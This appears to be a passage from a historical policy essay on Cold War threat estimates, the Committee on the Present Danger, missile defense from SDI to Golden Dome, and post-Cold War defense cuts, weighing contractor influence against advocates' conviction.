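| Within ten years it might challenge vital Western interests by force | By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament |

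Critics of the Team B report most often cite its forecast for the Backfire bomber. Lawrence Korb, a former Pentagon official, uses it in the Los Angeles Times article *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'* to argue that the whole report was grossly inaccurate. The bomber's fuel capacity was long disputed because it determined whether the plane could reach the United States and therefore whether a treaty should count it, as The Space Review explains. CIA analysts maintained that the Soviet Union had designed the bomber for targets in Europe and Asia, and later Soviet training and deployment supported this view.

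A defender of the panel could attribute part of the shortfall to diplomacy, since the Soviet Union promised in 1979 to build no more than 30 Backfires a year. But that defense would weaken the panel's claim that SALT did not moderate the Soviet buildup.

The panel's reasoning had a deeper flaw, which was that it could never show a threat was absent. When the panel found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason for concern.

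Team B's defenders have a stronger case when they cite the CIA's record in the 1960s. The agencies had underestimated Soviet missile numbers year after year because analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would settle for a modest deterrent, which is close to the explanation Pipes gave. Even the Air Force's dissenting forecast in 1964, of 600 to 900 missiles, was far too low. But the buildup did not prove that the Soviet Union was planning for superiority. Garthoff calculates that the Soviet Union added 1,050 missiles and bombers from 1968 to 1972, after the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years. In 1980 the United States still had 9,200 strategic warheads and bombs, compared with the Soviet Union's 6,000.

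Team B's defenders also cite what former Soviet officials said after the Cold War. The fullest collection is *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull. Its interviews support Team B on one important point, that Soviet officers had planned to fight with nuclear weapons and had not adopted American theories of deterrence. But the officers also understood that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe and badly wanted to avoid one. Several described Soviet arms factories that could make the state buy weapons the armed forces had not requested. Some of what Team B took for a grand strategy was therefore the work of a Soviet military-industrial complex.

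According to Garthoff, every annual US estimate from 1974 to 1986 exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union was modernizing its strategic forces. Arms Control Wonk (2012) calls Team B the pivot from underestimates to overestimates, and adds that overestimating an adversary is usually safer for an analyst's career. The overestimates began two years before Team B met, which suggests that the career incentive mattered more than the panel did. Analysts had badly underestimated Soviet forces before and did not want to repeat the mistake.

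### The auditors' study of nuclear weapons

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, later examined whether such errors had affected what the Pentagon bought. In 1990 the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked it to evaluate a $350 billion program to modernize the nuclear triad (the bombers, land-based missiles and submarines that carry American nuclear weapons). GAO reviewed about 250 technical reports and conducted more than 200 interviews. It compared the weapons on their costs over 30 years and on seven measures, such as reliability and the ability to survive an attack. GAO completed eight classified reports in September 1992. Eleanor Chelimsky, who led the work, presented the results in June 1993 at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994).

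Chelimsky testified that the Pentagon's errors followed a pattern. Officials had overstated Soviet threats and the likely performance of new weapons, and understated the performance of existing weapons and the cost of new ones. All four errors favored buying more weapons. The Air Force had justified the B-2 bomber partly by forecasting a growth in Soviet air defenses that never happened. It had also cited the age of the B-52, though the B-52's airframes had reached only about half their expected life. Those who feared that a surprise attack could destroy America's land-based missiles relied on the highest estimates of Soviet missiles' accuracy, explosive yield and reliability. They also ignored the American submarines and bombers that would strike back.

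The Pentagon answered that forecasts always miss. Chelimsky replied in writing that honest errors should go in both directions, while these nearly always went in one. That is strong evidence that the errors were not random, though it does not by itself establish bad faith. Planners who prepare for the worst case will consistently overestimate threats, and many consider this prudent. But prudence cannot explain the optimistic forecasts for new weapons, since a cautious planner would expect a new bomber to cost more and perform worse than promised. Enthusiasm for new weapons better explains both the overestimated threats and the optimistic forecasts. Chelimsky blamed incentives within the armed services and the lack of an independent office strong enough to reject a bad study.

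GAO depended on the Pentagon for its data, but the Pentagon refused to release reliability figures for the Peacekeeper missile's warhead. A memo that reached GAO by accident showed that officials had also supplied false figures on how visible the B-1B bomber was to radar. William Perry, the deputy secretary of defense in the new Clinton administration, nonetheless called GAO's study excellent and accepted most of its main findings. He objected to judging weapons mainly by the cost of each warhead that reached its target, because the purpose of the force was to deter an attack. He also defended stealth aircraft, which had flown over Baghdad in 1991 without a loss.

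Cahn (1993), in *How We Got Oversold on Overkill*, read the study as proof that military officials had misinformed Congress to obtain a record defense buildup. The pattern of errors fits that reading, but Chelimsky's testimony did not establish a common purpose behind the errors or trace them to contractors. The study concerns what the armed services told Congress, so it is evidence about the Pentagon's part in the military-industrial complex more than about industry's.

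### The Committee on the Present Danger

James Conant, the president of Harvard, and Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime research, were among the founders of the first Committee on the Present Danger in December 1950. The committee campaigned for the rearmament that Nitze had urged on the government that year, and for stationing American troops in Europe. It dissolved in 1953, after the government had adopted much of its program and several members had joined the Eisenhower administration.

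Nitze helped revive the name. He and Eugene Rostow, a law professor and former State Department official, began organizing in the spring of 1976, before the Pipes panel met. They launched the new Committee on 11 November, nine days after Jimmy Carter won the presidency. Its first statement described a Soviet drive for dominance based on an unparalleled military buildup, which was also the theme of the Pipes report. Pipes and Nitze belonged to both groups. The Committee's other leaders included David Packard, who had been deputy secretary of defense under Nixon, and Lane Kirkland of the AFL-CIO, the federation of American labor unions. Many founders were Democrats who thought their party had drawn the wrong lesson from Vietnam.

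The Committee's members first showed their strength in February 1977, when Nitze testified against Paul Warnke, whom Carter had chosen to negotiate a second SALT treaty. On 9 March the Senate confirmed Warnke as negotiator by 58 to 40. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, so the result showed that Carter could lose a vote on the treaty.

For the next two years the Committee published pamphlets, commissioned polls and sent speakers to hundreds of debates and broadcasts. Its best argument came from Nitze, who calculated that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy most American missiles in their silos, and that the proposed treaty would do nothing to prevent this. He called for larger American forces before any agreement. As early as February 1978, Moynihan wrote that Team B's view had gone "from heresy to respectability".

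After Soviet missile tests in 1977 and 1978, the official estimate supported Nitze's argument, predicting that American silos would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981. The agencies did not conclude until early 1984 that they had overestimated Soviet missile accuracy. Committee members were therefore campaigning on the government's mistake, and they added the most alarming interpretation of what Soviet leaders would do with such an advantage.

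### Who paid for the Committee

Packard provided the start-up money. He was a founder of Hewlett-Packard, an electronics company whose customers were mostly civilian but which also sold instruments to the military and its contractors. He gave as a rich man with long-held views on defense, though part of his fortune came from the company.

To protect its reputation, the Committee announced that it would accept no more than $10,000 a year from any one source and nothing from people or companies that earned much of their income from defense work. Because of this announcement, people often say that the Committee refused contractor money. It probably took no checks from the big arms companies, but the evidence is mainly the Committee's own word, since the law did not require such groups to publish their donors. The rule also allowed donations from wealthy individuals like Packard who had partial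 interests in military sales.

The cap does not seem to have bound every donor. Foundations controlled by Richard Mellon Scaife, an heir to a banking and oil fortune, gave the Committee hundreds of thousands of dollars by the early 1980s. Scaife funded much of the conservative movement at the time, including groups concerned with taxes, courts and the press, which suggests he was motivated more by political belief than by an interest in missile sales. The Committee's budget was small compared with a large contractor's lobbying resources. Its main assets were its members' reputations and their willingness to spend years on the subject.

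### SALT II and Afghanistan

On 18 June 1979, Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which set equal limits on each side's long-range missiles and bombers. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee endorsed it in November by only 9 votes to 6, and in December a majority of the Armed Services Committee backed a report that found the treaty contrary to American security interests. The treaty's chances had also suffered when senators learned in late summer of a Soviet brigade in Cuba, which turned out to have been there for years, and when Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in November.

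The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone debate on the SALT II treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. The invasion was the immediate cause, and it would have been enough even without a campaign against the treaty, because few senators would have approved an agreement with Moscow that winter.

The Committee probably helped to weaken support for the treaty in the months before the Soviet invasion, which then ended its chance of ratification. Carter lacked the 67 secure votes that could have let the Senate approve the treaty in the autumn, before the invasion. He tried to win over undecided senators by promising more military spending and a new missile, the MX, and these promises were worth a great deal to contractors. The Committee was one cause of the delay, along with the uproar over Cuba, the Soviet buildup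 and Senator Henry Jackson, who led the opposition in the Senate.

Ronald Reagan joined the Committee's board in 1979 and, as president, gave posts to more than thirty of its members. Richard Allen became national security adviser, William Casey ran the CIA, Jeane Kirkpatrick became ambassador to the United Nations, and Pipes joined the White House staff. Rostow and Nitze, who had led the fight against SALT II, received the main arms control posts. Military spending was already rising under Carter, but the new officials raised it much faster.

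### A campaign that ran on conviction

Contractors gained from these events but did little to bring them about. The Advisory Board demanded an outside review, and scholars, retired officers and Air Force intelligence argued that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority. Taxpayers funded Team B, while Packard, Scaife and other private donors funded the Committee. Both efforts would probably have gone ahead without arms companies, though the companies' readiness to build new missiles and bombers made the recommended policies easier to carry out.

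The simplest explanation is that Nitze and his colleagues believed their argument, since Nitze had already made it in 1950 while working for a Democratic president. The members also had other motives. Carter had given Nitze no post, and leading an opposition is one way back into government.

Limits on corporate donations or on the revolving door would therefore not have stopped them. A more balanced panel or earlier publication of the doubts about Soviet missile accuracy might have made a difference. The same would apply to a state-lab alliance, because officials and independent experts who sincerely believe that a rival country is about to gain a decisive lead in AI can resist limits even if no lab pays them.

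People who act from conviction can also change course, which is harder for a supplier. In July 1982, during talks on medium-range missiles in Europe, Nitze worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart on a walk in the woods near Geneva. It went beyond his instructions, and both governments rejected it. Five years later, Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated the missiles.

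## Missile defense from Reagan's speech to the end of the ABM Treaty

Nitze and most of his allies wanted more American missiles. Daniel Graham, the retired general on the Pipes panel, also wanted a defense against Soviet missiles. This conflicted with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in May 1972 with no end date. The campaign for missile defense continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 2002 the United States left the treaty, giving up a form of restraint it had observed for thirty years and adopting a policy from which arms companies stood to earn a great deal.

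### Why a limit on defenses counted as restraint

Under the treaty neither country could defend its whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could have two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, until a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying defenses based at sea, in the air or in space.

Many people found it strange to forbid a country to defend itself. When Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, proposed limits on defenses in June 1967, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin replied angrily that defense was moral and offense was not. McNamara's reasoning was that a defense would lead the other side to build more warheads. Suppose that country B has 1,000 warheads, that 200 of them would survive a surprise attack by country A, and that B considers 200 enough to deter A. Then A builds a defense that can stop 200 warheads.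 B cannot test this defense, so it plans for it to stop as many as 400. B now needs 600 surviving warheads to be sure that 200 get through. If one in five survives an attack, B needs 3,000 warheads in total.

| Situation | B's warheads | Survive A's attack | Stopped by A's defense | Reach A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has no defense | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| A builds a defense | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
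| B responds | 3,000 | 600 | 200 | 400 |

A has paid for a defense and now faces twice as much retaliation as before. If B attacked first, 2,800 warheads would arrive instead of 1,000. The period before B responds to the defense is also dangerous, because A might hope to attack without suffering retaliation, and B would have a reason to attack first in a crisis. If neither side builds a defense, both can stop at 1,000 warheads.

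The example assumes that B can add warheads about as cheaply as A can add interceptors. Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, turned this assumption into a test in February 1985. He said a defense was worth deploying only if it could survive an attack and cost less to enlarge than the missiles needed to overcome it. A poor country with a few missiles might be unable to keep up with a rich country's defense, and this later became the main argument for national missile defense.

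Suppliers lost the first dispute over missile defense. Western Electric was the prime contractor for Safeguard, a system to protect missile silos in North Dakota. Safeguard survived a Senate vote in 1969 only by a tie. The Army wanted a dozen sites but completed one. In October 1975, the day after the site became fully operational, the House of Representatives voted to close it.

### Who persuaded Reagan

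Reagan needed little persuading to support missile defense. In July 1979 he visited the underground headquarters in Colorado where officers watched for attacks on North America, and learned that they could track an approaching Soviet missile but could not stop it. Martin Anderson, an adviser who went with him, recommended missile defense in a campaign memo the next month.

Edward Teller, the physicist who had helped bring about Team B, encouraged Reagan's interest. He had shown Reagan the Livermore laboratory's work on missile defense in 1967, and in September 1982 he went to the White House to promote the X-ray laser, which would use a nuclear explosion in space to power beams against missiles. Graham preferred existing technology, and his organization, High Frontier, proposed 432 satellites carrying small interceptors. Its wealthy supporters included the brewer Joseph Coors and Karl Bendetsen,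 a retired paper company executive, who met Reagan in January 1982. The Pentagon was unconvinced, and Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, told Graham in November 1982 that he would not commit the country to a capability that did not exist.

At a meeting on 11 February 1983, the military chiefs told Reagan that missile defense deserved more attention, which gave him an opening to pursue it. The chiefs had been struggling to find a politically acceptable base for the MX missile, and Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, had recently talked with Teller. White House aides then added a passage on missile defense to a speech on the military budget. Most senior officials at the Pentagon and the State Department learned of the passage only days in advance. In the televised speech on 23 March, Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

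Engineers from industry had promoted related ideas before the speech. In 1977 Maxwell Hunter of Lockheed proposed putting lasers in orbit to shoot down missiles. In 1979 he and colleagues from TRW, the optics company Perkin-Elmer and the Draper Laboratory briefed senators with help from Malcolm Wallop, who had defended Team B in the Senate. Congress added some money for laser research. But Reagan did not adopt their plan, and no evidence has emerged that a company sought the speech. It surprised the companies, and they mostly followed Reagan's lead.

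### Where the money went

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which opponents called "Star Wars", combined existing research programs under a new Pentagon office. Its annual budget grew from $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3.5 billion by 1988, and it had spent about $30 billion by 1993. The largest contracts went to established aerospace firms such as Lockheed, Boeing, TRW and McDonnell Douglas, and much of the research went to Livermore, Los Alamos and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In one early round of contracts, the Pentagon paid ten companies about $1 million each to study the system's overall design, which meant that firms likely to build the system were also advising the government on it.

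By 1986 more than half of the faculty in the country's twenty leading physics departments had pledged not to accept SDI funds. At Livermore, Roy Woodruff, who ran the weapons program, thought Teller had misled officials in letters that described the X-ray laser as nearly ready for engineering. Woodruff resigned from his post in 1985 after the laboratory's director refused to let him send a correction. Although Livermore was a public laboratory run by a university, officials depended on it to judge its own invention, the same problem that arises when the government consults a contractor.

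In April 1987 the American Physical Society published a review of lasers and particle beams as weapons. Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work with lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the panel, which had access to secret data and included members from weapons laboratories. The panel concluded that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality, and that even finding out whether such weapons could work would take a decade or more. It did not study interceptors that destroy a missile by colliding with it, and SDI's managers were already moving toward those.

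In *Strategic Defenses* (1989), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, suggested that Congress might sharply reduce the administration's funding request for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) if military budgets stayed tight. The CBO added that SDI might then need a different mission.

### The treaty dispute and Reykjavik

SDI could not go far beyond research without violating the ABM Treaty's ban on testing defenses in space. In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, announced on television that the treaty allowed testing of defenses based on new physical principles, such as lasers. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had derived this reading from an appendix to the treaty. Most of the treaty's American negotiators rejected the new reading, though Nitze accepted it. After protests from allies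 and Congress, the administration said that the new reading was legally correct but that it would keep to the traditional one for the time being.

Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, studied the negotiating record and concluded in March 1987 that Sofaer was wrong. Congress then denied money for tests that broke the traditional interpretation, and Clinton's administration formally returned to it in 1993. Supporters of SDI could fairly complain that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, as its government admitted in 1989. But Congress's control of the budget protected the treaty even while the companies and the president shared an interest in weakening it.

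Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They came close to agreeing to halve their long-range nuclear weapons in five years and discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons in ten. Gorbachev insisted that SDI stay in the laboratory for those ten years. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, advised Reagan that the limit would kill the program. Reagan refused the condition, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

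SDI was the immediate reason for the failure, but the larger bargain might have collapsed anyway, because the military chiefs and the European allies were alarmed when they heard of it. Much of what the two leaders had discussed survived. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped limits on SDI as a condition for an agreement on medium-range missiles, and in 1991 he signed a treaty with President George H. W. Bush that cut long-range weapons by about a third. Reagan's admirers argue that fear of SDI brought Gorbachev to the table. But Gorbachev's scientists had told him that he could overcome it cheaply, which may explain why he dropped the condition. Reagan's motives at Reykjavik do not look commercial, since he repeatedly offered to share the finished defense with the Soviet Union.

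### From Soviet missiles to North Korean ones

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and the program lost its original purpose. Bush had already reduced its goal to stopping an accidental launch or a small attack. Clinton moved the emphasis to defenses against shorter-range missiles like those Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Missile defense research still received $3 to $4 billion a year, according to Foreign Policy In Focus, a group critical of the program. Contractors therefore had steady work even when the government had no plans to defend the country against long-range missiles.

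Conservative activists revived the idea of a national missile defense. According to the Carnegie Endowment (1997), a research institute that supported arms control, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for Security Policy persuaded Republicans to put missile defense into the Contract with America, their platform for the 1994 congressional elections. Former SDI officials led Heritage's study team. Republicans won both houses and in 1996 introduced a bill requiring a national missile defense by 2003, which they expected to embarrass Clinton. The bill divided Republicans instead, and House leaders withdrew it after CBO estimated that the system could cost as much as $60 billion.

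The intelligence agencies had also undercut the bill. A National Intelligence Estimate of November 1995 predicted that no country beyond the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states within 15 years. Supporters of missile defense thought the danger was much closer. Representative Bob Livingston had said North Korea would be able to threaten American territory within a year or two (Carnegie Endowment, 1998). Critics accused the agencies of bending the estimate to suit Clinton. In 1996, a panel led by Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, found no political interference and thought the technical case for the conclusion was even stronger than the estimate had presented. But the panel also found that the work was rushed and criticized it for leaving out Alaska and Hawaii.

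Congress then ordered another outside review, modeled on Team B but with more varied members. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, chaired the commission. Its nine members included Paul Wolfowitz, who had advised Team B, and the physicist Richard Garwin, a prominent critic of SDI. On 15 July 1998, the commission reported unanimously that North Korea and Iran could each acquire the ability to hit the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and that the United States might not know of the decision for several of those years.

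Rumsfeld's commission reached a different answer largely because it asked what a country could do if it bought foreign help, hid its work and accepted an unreliable missile. Intelligence analysts had estimated what each country was likely to do, assuming a development program with repeated flight tests. The commission also heard from engineers at Lockheed Martin and Boeing about how they would build a long-range missile from the technology of the Scud, a Soviet short-range missile that many countries owned. The engineers knew the subject, and their companies stood to gain from an alarming answer. Garwin could sign the report because it described possibilities without assigning them probabilities and did not recommend a missile defense. He later objected when politicians used it to argue for one.

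On 31 August 1998, less than seven weeks after the report, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. It failed to put a satellite in orbit, but the CIA had not expected a third stage, and the launch made the commission look prescient. Later events fit the 1995 estimate better. North Korea first flew a missile of intercontinental range in July 2017, seven years after the end of the 15-year period the estimate covered. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency still thought Iran would need until 2035 to build one, if it decided to.

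The launch did change votes in Congress. In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 for the National Missile Defense Act, which made it US policy to deploy a national missile defense as soon as the technology allowed. Clinton signed it in July and said he would decide on deployment by weighing the cost, the technology, the threat and the effect on arms control. The Pentagon had estimated the cost at $12.7 billion for the years to 2005. Boese (2000), in *Official Projections of NMD Costs Rise by Billions*, reported that estimates covering longer periods and a larger system were nearly three to five times as high. An interceptor failed in a test in July 2000, and in September Clinton left the decision to his successor. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, the failure and growing criticism had made it politically safe for him to do so.

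### Contractor money and the Center for Security Policy

In 1988 Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official under Reagan, founded the Center for Security Policy, a small Washington group that campaigned for missile defense and against arms control treaties. According to The Nation's *The Arms Lobby*, written early in George W. Bush's presidency, companies had given the Center more than $3 million since its founding, and Lockheed Martin and Boeing were major contributors. That was a little over $200,000 a year and more than a quarter of the Center's budget. Charles Kupperman, a Lockheed Martin vice president, sat on its board. The National Institute for Public Policy, which later reprinted the Team B report, also accepted corporate donations and had arms executives on its board, but it did not name its main donors.

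The Independent Working Group, formed in 2002 to consider missile defense after the ABM Treaty, also included people from industry. A membership list on the website of High Frontier, Graham's old organization, includes Kupperman and Jack Hammond, a Lockheed Martin scientist who had directed weapons programs at SDI.

William Hartung, a researcher at the World Policy Institute and a longtime critic of the arms industry, did much of the work to trace this money. In the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Interviews on "Missile Defense"*, he argued that Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon and TRW saw missile defense as a way to recover from falling share prices and profits. The four companies had given $2 million to 25 of the leading supporters of missile defense in Congress. These members already favored it, so the gifts are not evidence that money changed their minds.

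Hartung has described the relationship between believers and contractors in two ways. In The Nation's *Star Wars II* (2000), he and Michelle Ciarrocca wrote that the strongest push for missile defense came from "Reaganite true believers" in conservative think tanks, with contractors in support. The World Policy Institute press release *Report Documents Domestic "Axis of Influence" Pushing Missile Defense* (2002), issued for one of his reports, instead describes contractors, think tanks and military hardliners as a "well-coordinated network". The earlier account fits the evidence better, because Gaffney and Graham held their views before the companies gave them money, and most of the Center's budget came from other sources.

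Company money probably mattered most between 1992 and 1998, when there was no obvious enemy to defend against and a Democratic president had little interest in missile defense. Donations helped advocates keep offices and staff until a new threat revived interest in their cause. Several of them then entered government. The Center gave Rumsfeld its annual award in 1998. At its awards dinner in November 2001, Rumsfeld, by then defense secretary, joked that he could have called a staff meeting because so many of the Center's associates now worked for him.

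### Withdrawal and what followed

George W. Bush had promised a missile defense in his 2000 campaign, and he set aside Clinton's four tests. On 13 December 2001 he gave the six months' notice required to leave the ABM Treaty, saying the treaty prevented the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue states", the usual term for hostile countries such as North Korea, Iran and Iraq. The September 11 attacks made the public more willing to accept the decision but did little to support the argument for it, since the terrorists had used airliners rather than missiles. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argues that the focus on missiles had drawn attention away from warnings about terrorism. One such warning came from a commission co-chaired by Gary Hart, who as a senator had called Team B camouflage.

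Bush's defenders can point to North Korea, which tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and now has missiles that can reach American cities. A defense takes many years to build, so a government that waited for proof of the threat would have started too late. The United States began putting interceptors in silos in Alaska in 2004 and had 44 in Alaska and California by the end of 2017, the year North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile. The protection they offer is uncertain, because they have hit their targets in only a little over half of their tests, and the crews knew about the tests in advance.

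The defenders were also right that Russia would not respond with a sudden buildup. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. In May 2002 he and Bush signed a treaty to reduce each side's deployed long-range warheads from around 6,000 to between 1,700 and 2,200. Russia was short of money, and a few dozen interceptors could not have stopped its missiles, so the conditions of the numerical example did not apply.

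The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The slower reactions are harder to judge. Robert Joseph, who worked on the withdrawal in Bush's White House and defends missile defense in *Lessons Learned, and the Road Ahead* (2014), notes that Russia deployed short-range missiles in Kaliningrad to try to block American defenses in Poland and Romania. In 2018 Putin announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a maneuvering glide vehicle, both designed to evade defenses, and blamed the American withdrawal. He had an interest in blaming Washington, but engineers had begun work on the glide vehicle in the 1980s, partly in response to SDI. China has also greatly enlarged its missile force, and analysts disagree about how much American defenses contributed.

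The United States would probably have withdrawn from the treaty even without contractors' donations. Bush and his advisers were committed to withdrawing, the North Korean launch had given them a public argument for it, and the large Senate majority for the 1999 Act included many Democrats with no ties to Gaffney. Contractors gained when the missile defense budget roughly doubled to about $8 billion a year soon after Bush took office. They may have influenced the outcome most through the engineers who told Rumsfeld's commission what North Korea could build.

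### Golden Dome

President Trump revived the goal of defending the whole country. The 2024 Republican platform promised a national missile shield, and he ordered one on 27 January 2025, a week after taking office. The program, now called Golden Dome, includes space-based interceptors, which SDI planned but never deployed. The interceptors would ram missiles during the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, when the missiles' engines are still burning. Now that the ABM Treaty has ended, American law and budgets are the main limits on the program.

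The cost of Golden Dome is in dispute because the Pentagon has not published a design. In May 2025 Trump promised to finish the system within three years for $175 billion, and Michael Guetlein, the Space Force general in charge, later raised the figure to $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office based its estimates on the abilities that Trump's order called for.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Cost | What it covers |
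|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Trump | $175 billion | The whole system, complete in three years |
| May 2025 | CBO | Up to $542 billion | Space-based parts only, over 20 years |
| 2026 | Guetlein | $185 billion | The whole system |
| May 2026 | CBO | $1.2 trillion | The whole system, over 20 years |

SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) explains why the interceptors cost so much. An interceptor must be close to a missile within minutes of its launch, but satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most are too far away at any moment. CBO calculated that engaging ten missiles fired almost at once would take 7,800 satellites at $22 million each. A satellite lasts about five years, so the government would need to launch nearly 1,600 replacements a year.

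The interceptor system would need 780 satellites, costing about $17 billion, for each missile in the attack. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that the Sentinel, its expensive new intercontinental missile, would cost a little over $200 million apiece. On these figures, space-based interceptors fail Nitze's cost test by a factor of about 80, before counting replacements. Cheaper rockets would help only a little, since analysts attribute most of the cost to the interceptors (Albon, 2025, *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*). CBO also concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the full system (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

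In NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), Guetlein answers that outside analysts multiply the cost of old systems, which "is not what Golden Dome is doing". CBO acknowledges that the planned system may be much smaller than the one Trump ordered. But Guetlein's office did not brief CBO until late September 2026, five days before a Senate hearing on the program.

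New technology companies are competing with the traditional contractors. In April 2026 the Space Force awarded up to $3.2 billion to 12 companies for interceptor prototypes. They included Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, the drone maker Anduril, the space startup True Anomaly and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the frontier lab xAI. The companies advance through four milestones and can be dropped at each. Guetlein said in August that all 12 had passed the first, as Edwards reported in *Gen. Guetlein* (2026). But Bloomberg reported on 30 November that several had done poorly at it, according to Trend's *SpaceX scheidet bei Software-Auftrag für Raketenabwehr aus* (2026). Bloomberg said officials had therefore removed SpaceX, General Dynamics Mission Systems and the startup Turion Space from work on the satellites' control software, and Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly Aerospace from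 work on the interceptors.

SpaceX still has a large role. Faisal (2026), in *Pentagon Cuts SpaceX From Golden Dome Interceptor Group*, reports that the company is still competing to build interceptor hardware and is developing two military satellite networks. But if the Bloomberg account is right, Musk's connections did not keep SpaceX from losing part of the contest.

Nobody has yet shown that the interceptors can hit a missile from orbit. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first two large tests, one in New Mexico in June 2026, examined command software and the links between sensors and weapons. SpaceX and Northrop Grumman completed ground tests by August, and the Space Force plans flight demonstrations in 2027. China may have gone further. Novelly's *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (2026) relays a Reuters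 report that a Chinese satellite fired a weapon at a missile in October 2026, though it is unclear whether the weapon worked. The satellite went into orbit in March 2026, probably too soon after Trump's order to be a response to it, but supporters of Golden Dome can now cite a Chinese weapon as a reason to build the system.

Senator Jeff Merkley, the Oregon Democrat who requested CBO's estimate, calls Golden Dome a "massive giveaway to defense contractors". Contractors will certainly profit if it goes ahead, but its strongest sponsor is the president, as with SDI. An iron triangle would need stronger support from the congressional committee. Sarah Elfreth, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said in December that the program was more a priority of the administration than of the committee's members. Novelly reports in *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (2026) that all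 the program's money so far, $24.4 billion, has come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending without the 60 Senate votes most bills need. Almost all of the $17.5 billion requested for 2027 depends on another such bill. Guetlein warned in August that the program would probably end without that money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026).

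## Defense cuts after the Cold War and other tests of contractor power

Golden Dome depends on Congress's willingness to spend on the military, which the end of the Cold War tested more than any event since Vietnam. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the main reason for the American military budget but left the contractors, their lobbyists and their allies in Congress in place. If contractors control policy, spending should not have fallen far, so a deep cut would be strong evidence against that theory. A shallow cut would be harder to interpret, because other threats remained and the armed services had their own reasons to resist cuts.

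### How far spending fell

The budget figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2003* (2002), which adjusts them for inflation to 2003 dollars. The years are budget years, which begin the previous October. The job figures come from *Defense-related employment and spending, 1996–2006* (Thomson, 1998), a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Measure | High point | Later level | Change |
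|---|---|---|---|
| National defense budget | $474 billion (1985) | $309 billion (1998) | −35% |
| Procurement (buying weapons and equipment) | $144 billion (1985) | $49 billion (1998) | −66% |
| Research and development | $48 billion (1985) | $40 billion (1998) | −16% |
| Defense spending as a share of GDP | 6.2% (1986) | 3.1% (1998) | −50% |
| Active-duty troops | 2.17 million (1987) | 1.41 million (1998) | −35% |
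| Private-sector jobs tied to defense | 3.54 million (1987) | 2.12 million (1996) | −40% |
| Aerospace jobs tied to defense | 492,000 (1987) | 228,000 (1996) | −54% |

Procurement, the part of the budget that matters most to arms manufacturers, took the deepest cut. As the reductions began, the New York Fed expected procurement to account for nearly half of the decline in spending between 1987 and 1997. If contractors had controlled the budget, they would have protected procurement. The Pentagon had bought so many new weapons under Reagan that it could stop replacing them for several years without an obvious loss of strength. Research fared much better, which kept design teams employed and allowed work on the next generation of weapons to continue.

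The disappearance of the Soviet threat explains only part of the decline in the defense budget. The budget began to fall in 1986, and more than a quarter of the total decline had taken place by the 1989 budget, before the Berlin Wall opened. Congress was worried about the federal deficit and had passed a law in 1985 that threatened automatic cuts. The early cuts are still evidence against contractor control, since Congress made them while the companies could point to the Soviet Union as an enemy.

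### The Last Supper and the mergers

On 21 July 1993 Les Aspin, Clinton's first defense secretary, and his deputy William Perry gave a dinner at the Pentagon for the heads of the leading contractors. Norman Augustine, the head of Martin Marietta, named it the Last Supper. Perry told the executives to expect severe cuts. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he later recalled that he wanted them to plan for "a new low plateau" rather than a brief dip. The government expected only a few companies in each field to survive and indicated that it would not use antitrust law to stop them from merging.

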